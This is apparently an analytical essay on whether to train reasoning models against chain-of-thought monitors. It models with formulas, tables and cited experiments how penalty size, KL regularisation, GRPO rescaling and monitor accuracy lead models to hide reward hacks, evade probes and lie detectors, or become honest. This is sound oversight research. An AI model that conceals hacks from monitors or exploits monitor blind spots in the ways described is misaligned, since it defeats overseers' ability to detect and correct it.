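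Nobody knows what R is for a real training run. The post suggests estimating it by building several monitors with unrelated blind spots, training against some of them and testing with the rest. Its author concedes that the estimate might not hold in untested situations, and that the framework replaces a "vibe-check" about whether to train with another about how well the training will generalise. A commenter doubts that anyone could find enough such monitors, and adds that companies have an incentive to claim success either way. Another notes that strong schemers are undetectable by definition, so researchers can't build a confirmed example to practise on. The border between weak and strong schemers is probably fuzzy, and researchers would have to work near it.

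Critics who assume that R is low have no measurement of it either. But the developer takes the risk by training, and that risk goes up at R = 1. On this model, a developer who doesn't know R has a reason not to train against evidence of scheming unless it can accept more strong schemers. The post's author allows for accepting them when other safeguards would contain them, or when the developer is about to hand everything over to the AI, so that even a weak schemer would be catastrophic.

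### When monitoring matters less

*Should you train against the monitor?* extends this last exception over time. For a developer who can deploy only one model, the author is about 35% in favour of having trained it against the monitor, but calls this "not a robust opinion". The choice depends on how much safety comes from the model being aligned and how much from people being able to monitor it. Once people have deferred to AI systems, monitoring adds nothing, so training against the monitor loses nothing. The author expects safety to depend more and more on alignment over "crunch time", the critical period of AI development, and thinks developers should then slowly begin such training.

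The figures in the table show why this might be reasonable. If a handover is certain and any schemer would be disastrous, the chance of a good outcome rises from 30% to 75% even at R = 1, but this depends on the handover being certain. If the developer could still call it off, a monitor that flags 60% of possible models would give the developer a reason to do so. Training against the monitor in the months before the decision would remove that warning when it was most useful.

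Character training could give developers another reason to shape a model's CoT. *If character consistency between CoT and output blocks matters for character robustness* starts from the blogger nostalgebraist's observation that Claude's reasoning tends to read as though the assistant wrote it, whereas the reasoning of OpenAI's models often reads like a detached planner working out what the assistant ought to say. If a model does the right thing after reasoning as an honest assistant, training may strengthen its honest motives, but if it first predicts what an honest assistant would say, training may strengthen only its skill at prediction. A developer who wanted the model to have one character in both its reasoning and its output would probably have to train the CoT to sound like the assistant.

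The post's author does not recommend this, but describes it as an incentive that companies will face if the story is true. OpenAI staff told the author that they didn't expect consistency to be necessary, since GPT models have fairly robust characters despite the detached planner. The author is unpersuaded, because Claude's character seems even more robust and future models will need more robust characters than any today. That comparison is weak evidence, since the author admits that Anthropic may simply be better at character training. A developer could train the character without any CoT and hope that it spreads to the reasoning. The author doubts that it would, and thinks that if it did, the CoT would change about as much as under direct training. Either way, the argument is for reshaping the whole CoT, and it gives no reason to expect that light training pressure would be enough. Reshaping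 the CoT would also make honest-sounding reasoning much weaker evidence of honest motives.

### Two defences that disagree about strength

People who accept some training against CoT monitors can hold opposite views about how strong the penalty should be. Defenders of a weak penalty expect concealment to grow with the pressure, so they think the developer should keep the penalty small, perhaps using it only early in training or on a few kinds of task. Others favour a strong penalty with a good monitor because they expect concealment when misbehaviour is still worthwhile after the penalty. They think the developer should improve the monitor until hiding is difficult, then make the penalty large enough that honesty earns more reward.

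The essay's position is closer to the second group's. Its section on when such training may be safe calls for "sufficiently strong and diverse" proxies, and the results it cites on lie detectors and combined monitors support accurate detection rather than gentle penalties.

The test-overwriting task shows how both views can follow from the same reward formula. An unpenalised hack earns 3.5 and an honest attempt averages 1.55. If the monitor catches every hack the model admits to and 80% of those it tries to hide, with no false alarms, then at λ = 0.5 an open hack earns 3.0 and a hidden one averages 3.1. Hiding adds only 0.1, but either kind of hack still earns about twice as much as honesty. At λ = 3, hiding adds 0.6, six times as much, but a hidden hack averages only 1.1, less than an honest attempt. Honesty earns more than hidden hacking once λ exceeds about 2.4. If the monitor catches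 only 20% of hidden hacks, that threshold rises to nearly 10.

Defenders of weak penalties are right that the reward for hiding a hack grows with λ. But a large enough λ can also make honesty the best choice, as defenders of strong penalties argue, provided the monitor catches enough of the hidden hacks. If a large penalty and an accurate monitor produce an honest model, it doesn't follow that a small penalty with the same monitor would too. On these figures, the small penalty would leave hacking profitable.

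For a weak penalty to be safe, something other than the final balance of rewards must therefore keep the model from learning to hide its reasoning. KL regularisation might stop the model from changing enough to find a way to hide it, or training might end before the model finds one. The essay also speculates that if developers finished training the CoT before they began rewarding outcomes, the model would probably overwrite what it had learned in the first stage rather than look for a way to satisfy both rewards. That would avoid the concealment but lose much of the benefit of training the CoT.

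The two groups disagree about what happens when a developer raises λ and changes nothing else. The first expects more hidden hacking, while the second expects less once λ has passed the crossover. Both could be right over different ranges, with little concealment at very low λ, more in the middle, and less again once honesty earns more reward. In that case, a developer who started with a small penalty and cautiously increased it would reach the dangerous range before the safe one.

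## Does a smaller coefficient mean less concealment?

KL regularisation gives the clearest reason to expect a small coefficient to be safe. It penalises the model for moving away from its starting version, and when the coefficient is small, the gain from hiding a hack may not outweigh this KL penalty. There is an exact formula for the end point of this kind of training, so we can calculate how much concealment a given λ produces.

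### The end point of regularised training

KL divergence measures how far a trained model has moved from its starting version. It is an average over text that the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model is than the starting one to write that text. Regularised training maximises

average R(y) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is everything the model writes in one attempt, both CoT and answer. π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes y, and π(y) is the probability that the trained model does. The best possible trained model is

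π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the right-hand side by its total over all y gives the probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives this formula and interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) includes a short proof. A model falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*, which is zero only for π* itself.

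Physicists call the same expression the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the expression is the same whether the reward R comes from human preferences or from an automatic check such as a set of tests.

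Suppose that visible and hidden hacks earn the same task reward, and that the monitor flags every visible hack and no hidden ones. A visible hack then earns λ less than a hidden one. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other gives

(hidden : visible after training) = (hidden : visible before) × exp(λ/β)

A small λ limits the shift towards hiding only if it is small compared with β. The odds of hiding rise by about 10% at λ = β/10, 2.7-fold at λ = β, and 148-fold at λ = 5β. When λ is well below β, the effect is roughly proportional to λ. Above β, it grows much faster than λ.

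The critics' claim that any λ above zero favours hiding still holds here, since exp(λ/β) is always greater than 1. Their stronger conclusion, that hidden hacks take over, holds only as β approaches zero. Dymetman shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, the trained model in this limit produces only outputs that pass, in the same relative proportions as the starting model. Visible and hidden hacks would therefore keep their original ratio if there were no penalty, but even a tiny penalty leaves only the hidden hacks with the top reward, so the visible ones disappear. The limit matters in practice because, as Dymetman notes, some recent training recipes drop the KL term.

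Comparing hidden hacks with honest work gives a less welcome result for defenders of weak penalties. If the monitor flags neither, λ doesn't appear in the comparison at all:

(hidden : honest after training) = (hidden : honest before) × exp(g/β)

where g is the extra reward that a hack earns over honest work. A CoT penalty of any size takes probability away from visible hacks and divides it between honest work and hidden hacks in a ratio that λ can't change. This is the R = 1 case of the scheming model described earlier. There it was one possible value of an unknown coefficient, but here it follows from the formula.

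### A worked example

Suppose a starting model works honestly in 90% of attempts, hacks visibly in 9.9% and hides a hack in 0.1%. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, and either kind of hack earns 1 before the penalty. These figures are invented, and the percentages below are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments.

| β | λ | Honest | Visible hacks | Hidden hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
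| **0.05 (loose)** | 0 | 0.04% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| | 0.05 | 0.1% | 97.2% | 2.7% |
| | 0.25 | 2% | 39% | 59% |
| | 1 | 4% | about 0% | 96% |
| **0.25 (tight)** | 0 | 54.9% | 44.6% | 0.5% |
| | 0.05 | 59.7% | 39.8% | 0.5% |
| | 0.25 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% |
| | 1 | 97.7% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Under loose regularisation, a penalty coefficient (λ) of 0.05 causes little concealment, but it also does almost nothing to stop hacking, since 97% of attempts are still visible hacks. Raising λ to 0.25 substantially reduces visible hacks, but mostly by turning them into hidden ones. Hidden hacks become more common than visible hacks at λ = 0.23, while visible hacks don't become rarer than honest work until λ = 0.39. A penalty weak enough to avoid concealment therefore doesn't stop the hacking, and no value of λ makes honest work the most common result.

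Under tight regularisation, the largest penalty (λ = 1) gives the best result. The model is honest in 97.7% of attempts, and hidden hacks rise only from about 0.5% to 0.8% of attempts. But the monitor catches only 64% of the remaining hacks, compared with 99% of hacks without the penalty. Critics would worry about which hacks are in the hidden 0.8%.

So β decides whether a penalty can work, and λ decides how far the model moves towards the outcome that β allows. In this example, honest work can outnumber hidden hacks only if

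β > g / ln(honest ÷ hidden at the start) = 0.5 / ln 900 ≈ 0.074

A developer can also meet this condition by lowering g, the payoff to hacking. With β left at 0.05, cutting g from 0.5 to 0.1 would help as much against hidden hacks as raising β to 0.25. The developer might lower g by repairing the tests so that fewer hacks pass, which doesn't penalize the CoT.

Tight regularisation restrains useful learning too. Suppose that the starting model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and that a correct solution receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. At β = 0.05, the trained model would solve the problem almost every time. At β = 0.25, it would solve it about once in 180 attempts. A developer who wants large gains in ability therefore has a reason to choose weak regularisation, the setting in which penalties work worst.

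### When the monitor catches some hidden hacks

A hack can be hard to spot without being invisible. If the monitor flags each hidden hack with probability c, a hidden hack loses cλ on average, and the comparison with honest work becomes

(hidden : honest after training) = (hidden : honest before) × exp((g − cλ)/β)

A larger λ now helps, but the result depends heavily on how the monitor's mistakes are distributed. The next table keeps the loose β of 0.05 and gives the share of all attempts that are hidden hacks. In the middle column, the monitor has a 50% chance of catching each hidden hack. In the last column, it always catches half of the starting model's hidden hacks and never catches the other half, perhaps because of how the model words them.

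| λ | Monitor catches no hidden hacks | Catches each with a 50% chance | Always catches one half, never the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 10% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 20% | 87% |
| 1 | 96% | 0.1% | 92% |

The middle column rises and then falls, as suggested earlier. It peaks near λ = 0.4, where one in five attempts is a hidden hack. At λ = 1, the model is honest 99.9% of the time.

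In the last column, the monitor also starts with a 50% detection rate, but a strong penalty ends in 92% hidden hacking because training removes only the half of the hacks that the monitor detects. A language model used as a monitor probably falls between the two columns, since some of its errors are random and others recur whenever the same kind of reasoning appears. The recurring errors matter more as training continues, so a detection rate measured on the starting model's hacks is likely to overestimate detection later in training.

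A weaker monitor also needs a larger coefficient. With random errors, honest work outnumbers hidden hacks once λ exceeds about 0.16/c, which is 0.32 for a monitor that catches half of the hidden hacks and 1.6 for one that catches a tenth. If the monitor also flags honest work with probability f, the exponent becomes (g − (c − f)λ)/β. When f is greater than c, as it would be for a monitor that flags clumsy but honest reasoning more often than smooth dishonest reasoning, the penalty favours hidden hacks over honest work at every λ, though less at a small one.

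*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the quality of the checker matters in a similar way when an unreliable program scores answers. Without a KL term, the share of bad outputs goes to either zero or one, depending on the checker's errors. A KL term with any positive coefficient β makes the share settle between zero and one, but it can settle arbitrarily close to one if the checker is bad enough and β is small.

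The formula can also allow for hacks failing more often without a written plan, as mentioned earlier. If this lowers their average reward by s, the shift from visible to hidden hacks becomes exp((λ − s)/β). When λ is below s, visible hacks still earn more than hidden ones after the penalty, so there is a safe range for a weak penalty. In the loosely regularised example, though, λ has to reach 0.39 before honest work outnumbers visible hacks, so s would have to be about that large for the safe range to be of much use.

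### How GRPO can cancel the coefficient

Everything so far assumes that the training algorithm uses the reward at face value. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, does not. It samples a group of attempts at one prompt and converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage, which sets how strongly the update pushes that attempt up or down:

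Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose eight attempts all pass the task and earn 1, and the monitor flags four of them. With a penalty of λ = 1, the rewards are 1 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With λ = 0.01, the rewards are 1 and 0.99, the mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The same is true for any λ above zero, unless it is so small that it is comparable to the constant programmers add to avoid dividing by zero.

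At λ = 0, all eight rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update. As the developer lowers λ, the pressure on the CoT therefore stays at full strength until λ reaches zero, when it disappears.

When every attempt in a group is a hack, GRPO reinforces each hidden one more strongly if fewer of them are hidden. If only one of eight hacks is hidden, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the seven visible ones get −0.38 each, again for any positive λ.

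Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO's end point differs from the exponential formula, partly because of the rescaling and partly because its regularisation term behaves like a KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. When there are two possible answers and the groups are very large, the trained model gives the better-rewarded answer with probability at least 1/(1 + β²), however small its advantage in reward. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in Hugging Face's training library, that probability is at least 99.8%.

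If the two answers are a visible and a hidden hack, any positive penalty therefore leads to almost complete concealment, as long as the starting model sometimes hides its hacks. Under the exponential formula, by contrast, a penalty of λ = 0.04 at the same β would raise a 1% share of hidden hacks to only 2.7%. Vojnovic and Yun ignore clipping, which limits the size of each update, but clipping affects how quickly a model reaches its final behavior more than what that behavior is.

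*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tested calculations of this kind for a bonus that rewards diverse answers. The rescaling moved the predicted end point by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 9-billion-parameter model trained with groups of four and eight ended within 0.01 of the predictions.

The closest direct test of a small coefficient comes from a preprint about a different kind of reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks and gave them an extra reward tied to how well they predicted their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed the task, the extra reward supplied most of the variation in reward, and the rescaling amplified it. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of similar size, with no trend, and task success ended at 1% or below in all three runs.

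Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought Wang's agents back to the level of those trained without the extra reward. Gradually lowering the coefficient during training did not. This is a single author's result about predictions, not CoT penalties, but the algebra is the same whether every attempt fails or every attempt passes.

### Where the coefficient still counts

In a group with mixed task results, most of the spread in reward comes from the task reward, so λ still sets the strength of the penalty roughly as intended. Suppose that four of eight attempts fail and earn 0, while two visible and two hidden hacks pass. The advantage of a hidden hack then exceeds that of a visible one by only 0.02 with λ = 0.01, by 0.21 with λ = 0.1, and by 2.3 with λ = 1. *CorrGRPO* (2026) makes the general point that when a reward has several components, the largest-scale ones can dominate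 the shared rescaling.

This protection weakens as hacking becomes more common. If half of all attempts are successful hacks, the chance that all eight attempts in a group are successful hacks is 0.4%. At a hack rate of 90% it is 43%, and at 98% it is 85%. So under GRPO, a penalty that was too small to prevent hacking can become a strong pressure to hide it once hacking is common, even if λ stays the same.

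Some versions of the algorithm avoid the problem by leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that Dr. GRPO and the training of DeepSeek-V3.2 both do this. In the group of eight with four flags, the advantages then become +λ/2 and −λ/2, which shrink with λ as a developer would expect. Vojnovic and Yun show that leaving out the division and also correcting the regularisation term makes GRPO match the exponential formula.

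Liu and colleagues' own method rescales each reward separately before adding them with weights, so λ again affects the balance between the task and the monitor. But they also found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model tends to maximise the easier one whatever the weights. Keeping suspicious phrases out of a CoT may well be easier than solving a hard problem honestly, so the model might prioritise it even when λ is small.

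A monitor that gives graded scores might also rate eight harmless attempts between 0.02 and 0.04 for no good reason. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows how GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation magnifies very small differences into values of order one, which amplifies noise when the true differences are small. If those eight attempts earned equal task rewards, GRPO would train the model on the noise in the monitor's scores at full strength.

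A report that a developer used "a small penalty" means little without the details of the algorithm. Zhou and Tao standardised the monitor's score within each group before multiplying it by the coefficient, and GRPO then rescaled the total. They conclude that their coefficient "has no common unit" with the raw reward.

### Before training reaches the end point

The exponential formula describes a finished optimisation, but most training runs stop earlier. As a simplification, suppose that each training step multiplies the probability of every output by exp(ηR), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After T steps, the result is the same formula with 1/(ηT) in place of β, even if training has no KL term. Training for fewer steps therefore has the same effect as using a larger β.

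With η = 0.02 and λ = 1, the worked example reaches its tight row after 200 steps and its loose row after 1,000. Hacking falls from 10% of attempts to about 2% at step 200. Hidden hacks then overtake honest work at around step 680 and make up 96% of attempts by step 1,000. The model that Anwar and colleagues penalised followed the same pattern. Real training doesn't follow this simple rule, so only the shape of the curve is comparable. That shape suggests that early improvement under a penalty is weak evidence that continuing the penalty is safe.

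Researchers knew this rise and fall before anyone trained against a CoT monitor. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the imitations. As a model moved away from its starting version, its score from the stand-in first rose and later fell. For reinforcement learning the curve followed

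true score = d·(a − b·log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to the data. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early. It limited how far the model went but didn't measurably improve the true score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

Gao and colleagues also caution that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence. Making a model always do something it originally did with probability p, while changing nothing else, takes a KL divergence of ln(1/p). If the starting model hides a hack once in 1,000 attempts, making it always hide the hack therefore takes a divergence of 6.9. Picking the best of 1,000 samples, which is mild optimisation by Gao and colleagues' standards, already produces a divergence of about 6. A long CoT contains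 thousands of words, so a model could learn to leave out the few that matter while remaining close to its starting version by this measure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same kind of curve in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) concluded that the safe KL distance for optimising against a reward model grows with the logarithm of the number of answer comparisons it was trained on. Ten times as much data therefore adds only about 2.3 units. If CoT monitors behave similarly, more training data would raise the safe penalty strength only slowly.

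*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers where to use a limited number of reliable labels to repair the proxy before optimising against it. For a CoT penalty, this would mean labelling the kinds of reasoning that training is likely to favour, as well as those the starting model often writes. However, all this work measures average quality. In the tightly regularised example, average behaviour improves while the surviving hacks become harder to see, so a rising true score can't rule out concealment.

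### Hacks that training never finds

The formula also assumes that training can reach every output the starting model gives some probability. Language models give almost any text a probability above zero, but training reinforces only the outputs it samples. A run of 1,000 steps with 128 attempts per step makes 128,000 attempts. A hidden hack with a probability of one in 100 million would almost certainly never occur in that run, even if β were so small that the formula predicted the hack would take over completely. A penalty of either low or high strength could then remove the visible hacks and leave mostly honest work.

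The rarity of hidden hacks protects against concealment less than these figures suggest, because a model can learn to hide a hack gradually. It may write out a full plan at first, then only a passing remark that the monitor flags less often, then nothing about the hack. Learning each version makes the model more likely to sample the next. Under GRPO, the first hidden hack in a group of visible ones also gets the strongest reinforcement.

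A model may also be unable to match the formula's mixture exactly. Dymetman considers this the usual case in practice, and argues that lowering β then tends to concentrate the model on a few high-reward outputs instead of preserving their original proportions. The model could then settle on one style of hack, and whether that style is visible could depend on chance.

Zhou and Tao's runs show that a real run can stop far from the theoretical end point. They used a coefficient of 1 and a β of 0.0001. Their rescaled penalty isn't strictly comparable with λ, but taken at face value, λ/β is 10,000, which in theory is large enough for any available way around the penalty to take over completely. After 120 steps, three of the six runs had switched almost entirely to hacking. In the other three, between 70% and 79% of the solutions that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, so the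 values of λ and β didn't determine the outcome for a run of that length.

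## What experiments show about strength, monitor quality and what is penalised

An ideal experiment on low strength would train the same model several times against a monitor that reads its CoT, changing only λ between runs. A search found no published experiment of this kind. Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read CoT text, and so did Anwar and colleagues when they tested the same effect in a small model, but both studies only compared a penalised model with an unpenalised one. The experiments that varied the penalty used probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its text.

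Wong and colleagues tried three sizes of penalty. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty together with KL regularisation. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) kept the penalty fixed but varied the detector's accuracy and the regularisation. Zhou and Tao repeated the same training with different random seeds.

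| | Model and task | What the monitor read | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wong and colleagues** | Qwen3-4B; programming problems with tests the model could overwrite; no CoT | Internal activity | Penalty size |
| ***The Obfuscation Atlas*** | Programming problems that reward hard-coded answers | Internal activity | Penalty size and β |
| **Cundy and Gleave** | Llama-3.1-8B; questions with a truthful and a deceptive answer; no CoT monitor | Internal activity of the original model as it processed each answer | Detection rate, β and training method |
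| **Zhou and Tao** | Llama-3.1-8B; short programming problems with hidden tests | How early the model settled on its answer, or its internal activity | Random seed and type of monitor; coefficient fixed at 1 |

### Three sizes of penalty

Wong and colleagues used the test-overwriting task, where a successful hack earns a reward of 3.5. They tested penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 for a flagged attempt, and ran every setting ten times for 400 steps. The smallest penalty did not reduce hacking at all. The model learned to hack despite the penalty, without having to evade the probe first. Larger penalties kept hacking lower.

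The probe's accuracy may explain much of this. On a labelled set of attempts, it caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the rest. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, as they did when hacking began to spread, the average rewards are:

| Penalty | Hack | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

These averages are calculated, not measured in the training runs. They suggest that the weakest penalty failed because hacking still earned about twice as much reward as honesty, even without evading the probe. The two would earn the same at a penalty of about 4.7. In this experiment, the weakest penalty avoided teaching the model early evasion but also did nothing useful.

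Strong penalties also caused problems. To measure evasion, Wong and colleagues compared the probe's score on the trained model's internal activity with its score on the original model's. A lower score for the trained model meant its internals had moved away from what the probe detects. This shift tended to be larger when the penalty made up more of the reward, though the correlation was weak (−0.24, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). When they made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and used the largest size, 40% of runs collapsed, with models no longer trying to solve the problems and mostly returning short, useless programs that the probe did not flag.

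In the penalised runs, the models first hacked in ways that the probe already tended to miss, and their internal activity shifted only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. This order fits the earlier calculation that GRPO's rescaling, which Wong and colleagues kept, strengthens the pressure from a monitor once hacking is common, though they did not test this explanation.

Internal activity can shift even in a model that isn't hacking. In one run, a very sensitive probe at first flagged about 60% of attempts, all wrongly. The model never started hacking, but by the end of training the probe flagged almost nothing, and internal activity had shifted about half as much as in runs with hacking. This supports the critics' worry that a penalty can weaken a detector while the behaviour looks fine. It is less clear whether this probe would still have caught a hack.

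Using easier problems reduced hacking without any penalty. Wong and colleagues switched to a set that raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%, and only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack, compared with all of them on the harder set. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems made little difference. An honest attempt earns more reward on an easy problem, so using easier problems is another way to lower g in the earlier formula.

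### How often the monitor has to be right

Cundy and Gleave, of FAR.AI, asked when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to fool the detector. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app's assistant has a note about a recent fault, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. They trained the detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They trained a reward model on preferences based on these values, then used GRPO to train the language model against it.

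When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers, and nearly all of those lies went undetected. When the detector caught more than about 80%, the model usually became honest. The exact threshold depended on the details of training, and Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%.

The detector had to be much better than average rewards alone would require. If a detector catches a share t of lies at random, lying earns an average reward of 2 − 3t, which is less than the reward of 1 for the truth once t is above one third. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, a randomly chosen lie would earn about 0.3. But the model trained with that detector lied in 93% of its answers, because it had learned to tell the lies that the detector missed. This is the difference between random and consistent errors in the earlier calculations.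 A developer who sets a penalty from the monitor's average detection rate is therefore likely to set it too low.

Wong and colleagues tested this difference more directly. They made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, so that the errors had no pattern for the model to learn. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these monitors did at least as well as real probes and language-model judges whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

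The judges used by Wong and colleagues are the closest thing in these experiments to a CoT monitor, although they read the model's code and explanations rather than its chain of thought. The penalty used with these judges was always 3. Before training, two of them, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, each caught about 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 4% of other attempts. At those rates, a penalty of 3 makes hacking and honesty almost equally rewarding. Despite their similar initial scores, GLM 5.1 lost less of its accuracy during training, and the models trained with it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

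Evasion also carried over to judges that were not used in training. In three runs that trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three held-out judges fell by 30% to 34%. All four judges used the same prompt, so a more varied set might have done better. Still, this is direct evidence that a similar held-out monitor gives a developer much less independent information than it appears to.

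The best results in two other environments came from strong interventions with good judges. One environment rewarded a medical chatbot for agreeing with patients' mistaken guesses, and the other rewarded biographies for the number of claims they contained, true or not. Wong and colleagues used a more capable judge, made it flag more attempted hacks and added easier examples. In the medical environment, false agreement fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. In the biography environment, the judge fully suppressed the hallucination that had dominated the unmonitored runs. A probe did poorly there, catching 68% of the relevant examples in its own training data but only about 30% of the hacks that appeared as hacking rose sharply.

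However, making a monitor more sensitive can sometimes do harm. In Cundy and Gleave's main experiment, a reliable reviewer checked each flagged answer, so truthful answers lost no reward when the detector wrongly flagged them. They also tried a version without the reviewer, in which every flagged answer lost reward. In that version, lying became more common again in some runs where the detector caught 90% to 100% of lies, perhaps because the false alarms provided more information about the detector during training. These results are preliminary, but most CoT penalties would also lack a reviewer, so this version resembles them more closely.

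The main experiment may also make high detection rates look safer than they are. When few lies escape detection, the reward model is trained on few examples of them and may not learn to distinguish them from the lies that were caught. Cundy and Gleave tested a reward model with better information about which lies the detector had caught. Training then needed a detection rate of about 75% to produce an honest model, up from about 60% without the better information. They doubt that the reward model's lack of information explains the whole pattern. But a CoT penalty usually puts the monitor's verdict directly into the reward, so the required detection rate might be higher still.

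### Regularisation and exploration

Cundy and Gleave found that KL regularisation partly compensated for a mediocre detector. When the detection rate was about 70%, models trained with a KL coefficient (β) below 0.05 gave undetected lies in about 90% of their answers, and lying fell towards zero as β rose. When the detection rate was about 91%, changing β mattered much less. At β = 0.001, the model's answers all followed one template.

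*The Obfuscation Atlas*, also from FAR.AI, found a similar pattern when it varied the size of the penalty. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Taufeeque and colleagues used programming tasks where models learned to hard-code test answers, and trained them against probes that had been trained to detect deception in other settings. Some models changed their internal activity so that the probe no longer fired, and others justified the hack in their output. Training produced honest models when the penalty and the KL regularisation were both high enough. Zhou and Tao say their own β, 0.0001, falls in a part of that sweep where reward hacking and probe evasion were common.

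This is the best evidence that training against a detector can produce honesty, and it supports strong penalties under tight regularisation. It doesn't support weak penalties, because reducing the penalty far enough from one of the honest settings would leave the range of settings where honesty appeared. The tightly regularised worked example in the previous section had the same pattern. Cundy and Gleave's results can't settle the matter, because they kept the rewards fixed.

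Developers may be unwilling to use such tight regularisation. Cundy and Gleave warn that training for modern reasoning models uses ever lower values of β. Their own default was 0.1, while Wong and colleagues used 0.001 and Zhou and Tao 0.0001. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, but the gaps are large. A penalty that works at 0.1 might fail at the lower values.

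Cundy and Gleave also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs instead of sampling new answers from the model. The resulting models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and β made no significant difference. They had little opportunity to discover which lies the detector would miss, so the result supports the argument that training can't reinforce concealment it never samples. But reinforcement learning improves reasoning models largely by letting them explore, so a developer who wants those gains probably can't avoid the risk by switching to DPO.

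### From internal activity to written reasoning

Cundy and Gleave's findings apply to text monitors more closely than the word "probe" suggests. Their detector read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed a response, not the activity of the model in training. The trained model could change the detector's output only by changing the wording of its response, as with a text monitor, so the finding that models learn which wording escapes a detector should also apply to text monitors.

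But the detector judged answers, so each lie was in the text it examined. Under a CoT penalty, a model can also keep hacking and stop writing about it. Whether that is easier than writing a lie the detector misses depends on how much the model needs a written plan, and experiments without a CoT can't settle that question.

Unlike a text monitor, the probes in Wong and colleagues' *The Obfuscation Atlas* read the model's internal activity during training, so the model could evade a probe by changing its internals while writing much the same text. KL regularisation does little to prevent this evasion because it measures changes in the text's probability. It may restrain a model more effectively when the monitor reads text. The paper also describes training that optimised directly against the probe's output, which let the training algorithm calculate how to change the model's internals to lower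 the score. An ordinary reward does not provide this information, although the paper's own runs showed that a reward was enough to produce the shift.

It therefore seems reasonable to expect better monitors and tighter regularisation to help against concealment in the CoT too. Specific numbers, such as a detection rate of 80% or a break-even penalty of 4.7, apply only to the experiments that produced them.

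### The same penalty with different random seeds

Zhou and Tao's results show how much the outcome can depend on chance. They judged how early the model had settled on an answer by cutting its reasoning off partway through, having it answer several times from there, and measuring how often it gave the answer it had eventually reached. Hard-coding a visible test takes little thought, so a model that does this can settle on its answer early. One version of the penalty used five cut-off points, and the other used one, a quarter of the way through. A third group of runs used a probe.

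| Monitor in training | Attempts that hacked at the end, by run | Median score in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Five cut-off points | 15.6%, 93.8%, 88.3% | 0 |
| One cut-off point | 93.0%, 13.3%, 9.4% | 0 |
| Probe | 95.3%, 96.9%, 96.1% | Practically 0 |
| None | 98.4% (one run) | Not applicable |

The average scores were no better a guide to hacking than the medians. Among the runs with one cut-off point, the one that hacked most had the lowest average score. Its reasoning opened with general remarks that delayed the answer until after the cut-off, and it then hacked.

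Small experiments on λ are hard to interpret because runs with identical settings differ so widely. If every run had an even chance of turning to hacking, whatever the penalty, an experiment with one run at each of four penalty sizes would show an apparent threshold, with honest runs on one side and hacking on the other, more than a third of the time. Three runs per setting are not much better. Zhou and Tao calculate that even if all three runs hacked under one monitor and none did under another, a standard significance test would give p = 0.1. Wong and colleagues' ten runs per setting are therefore a strength, although they trained only one small model.

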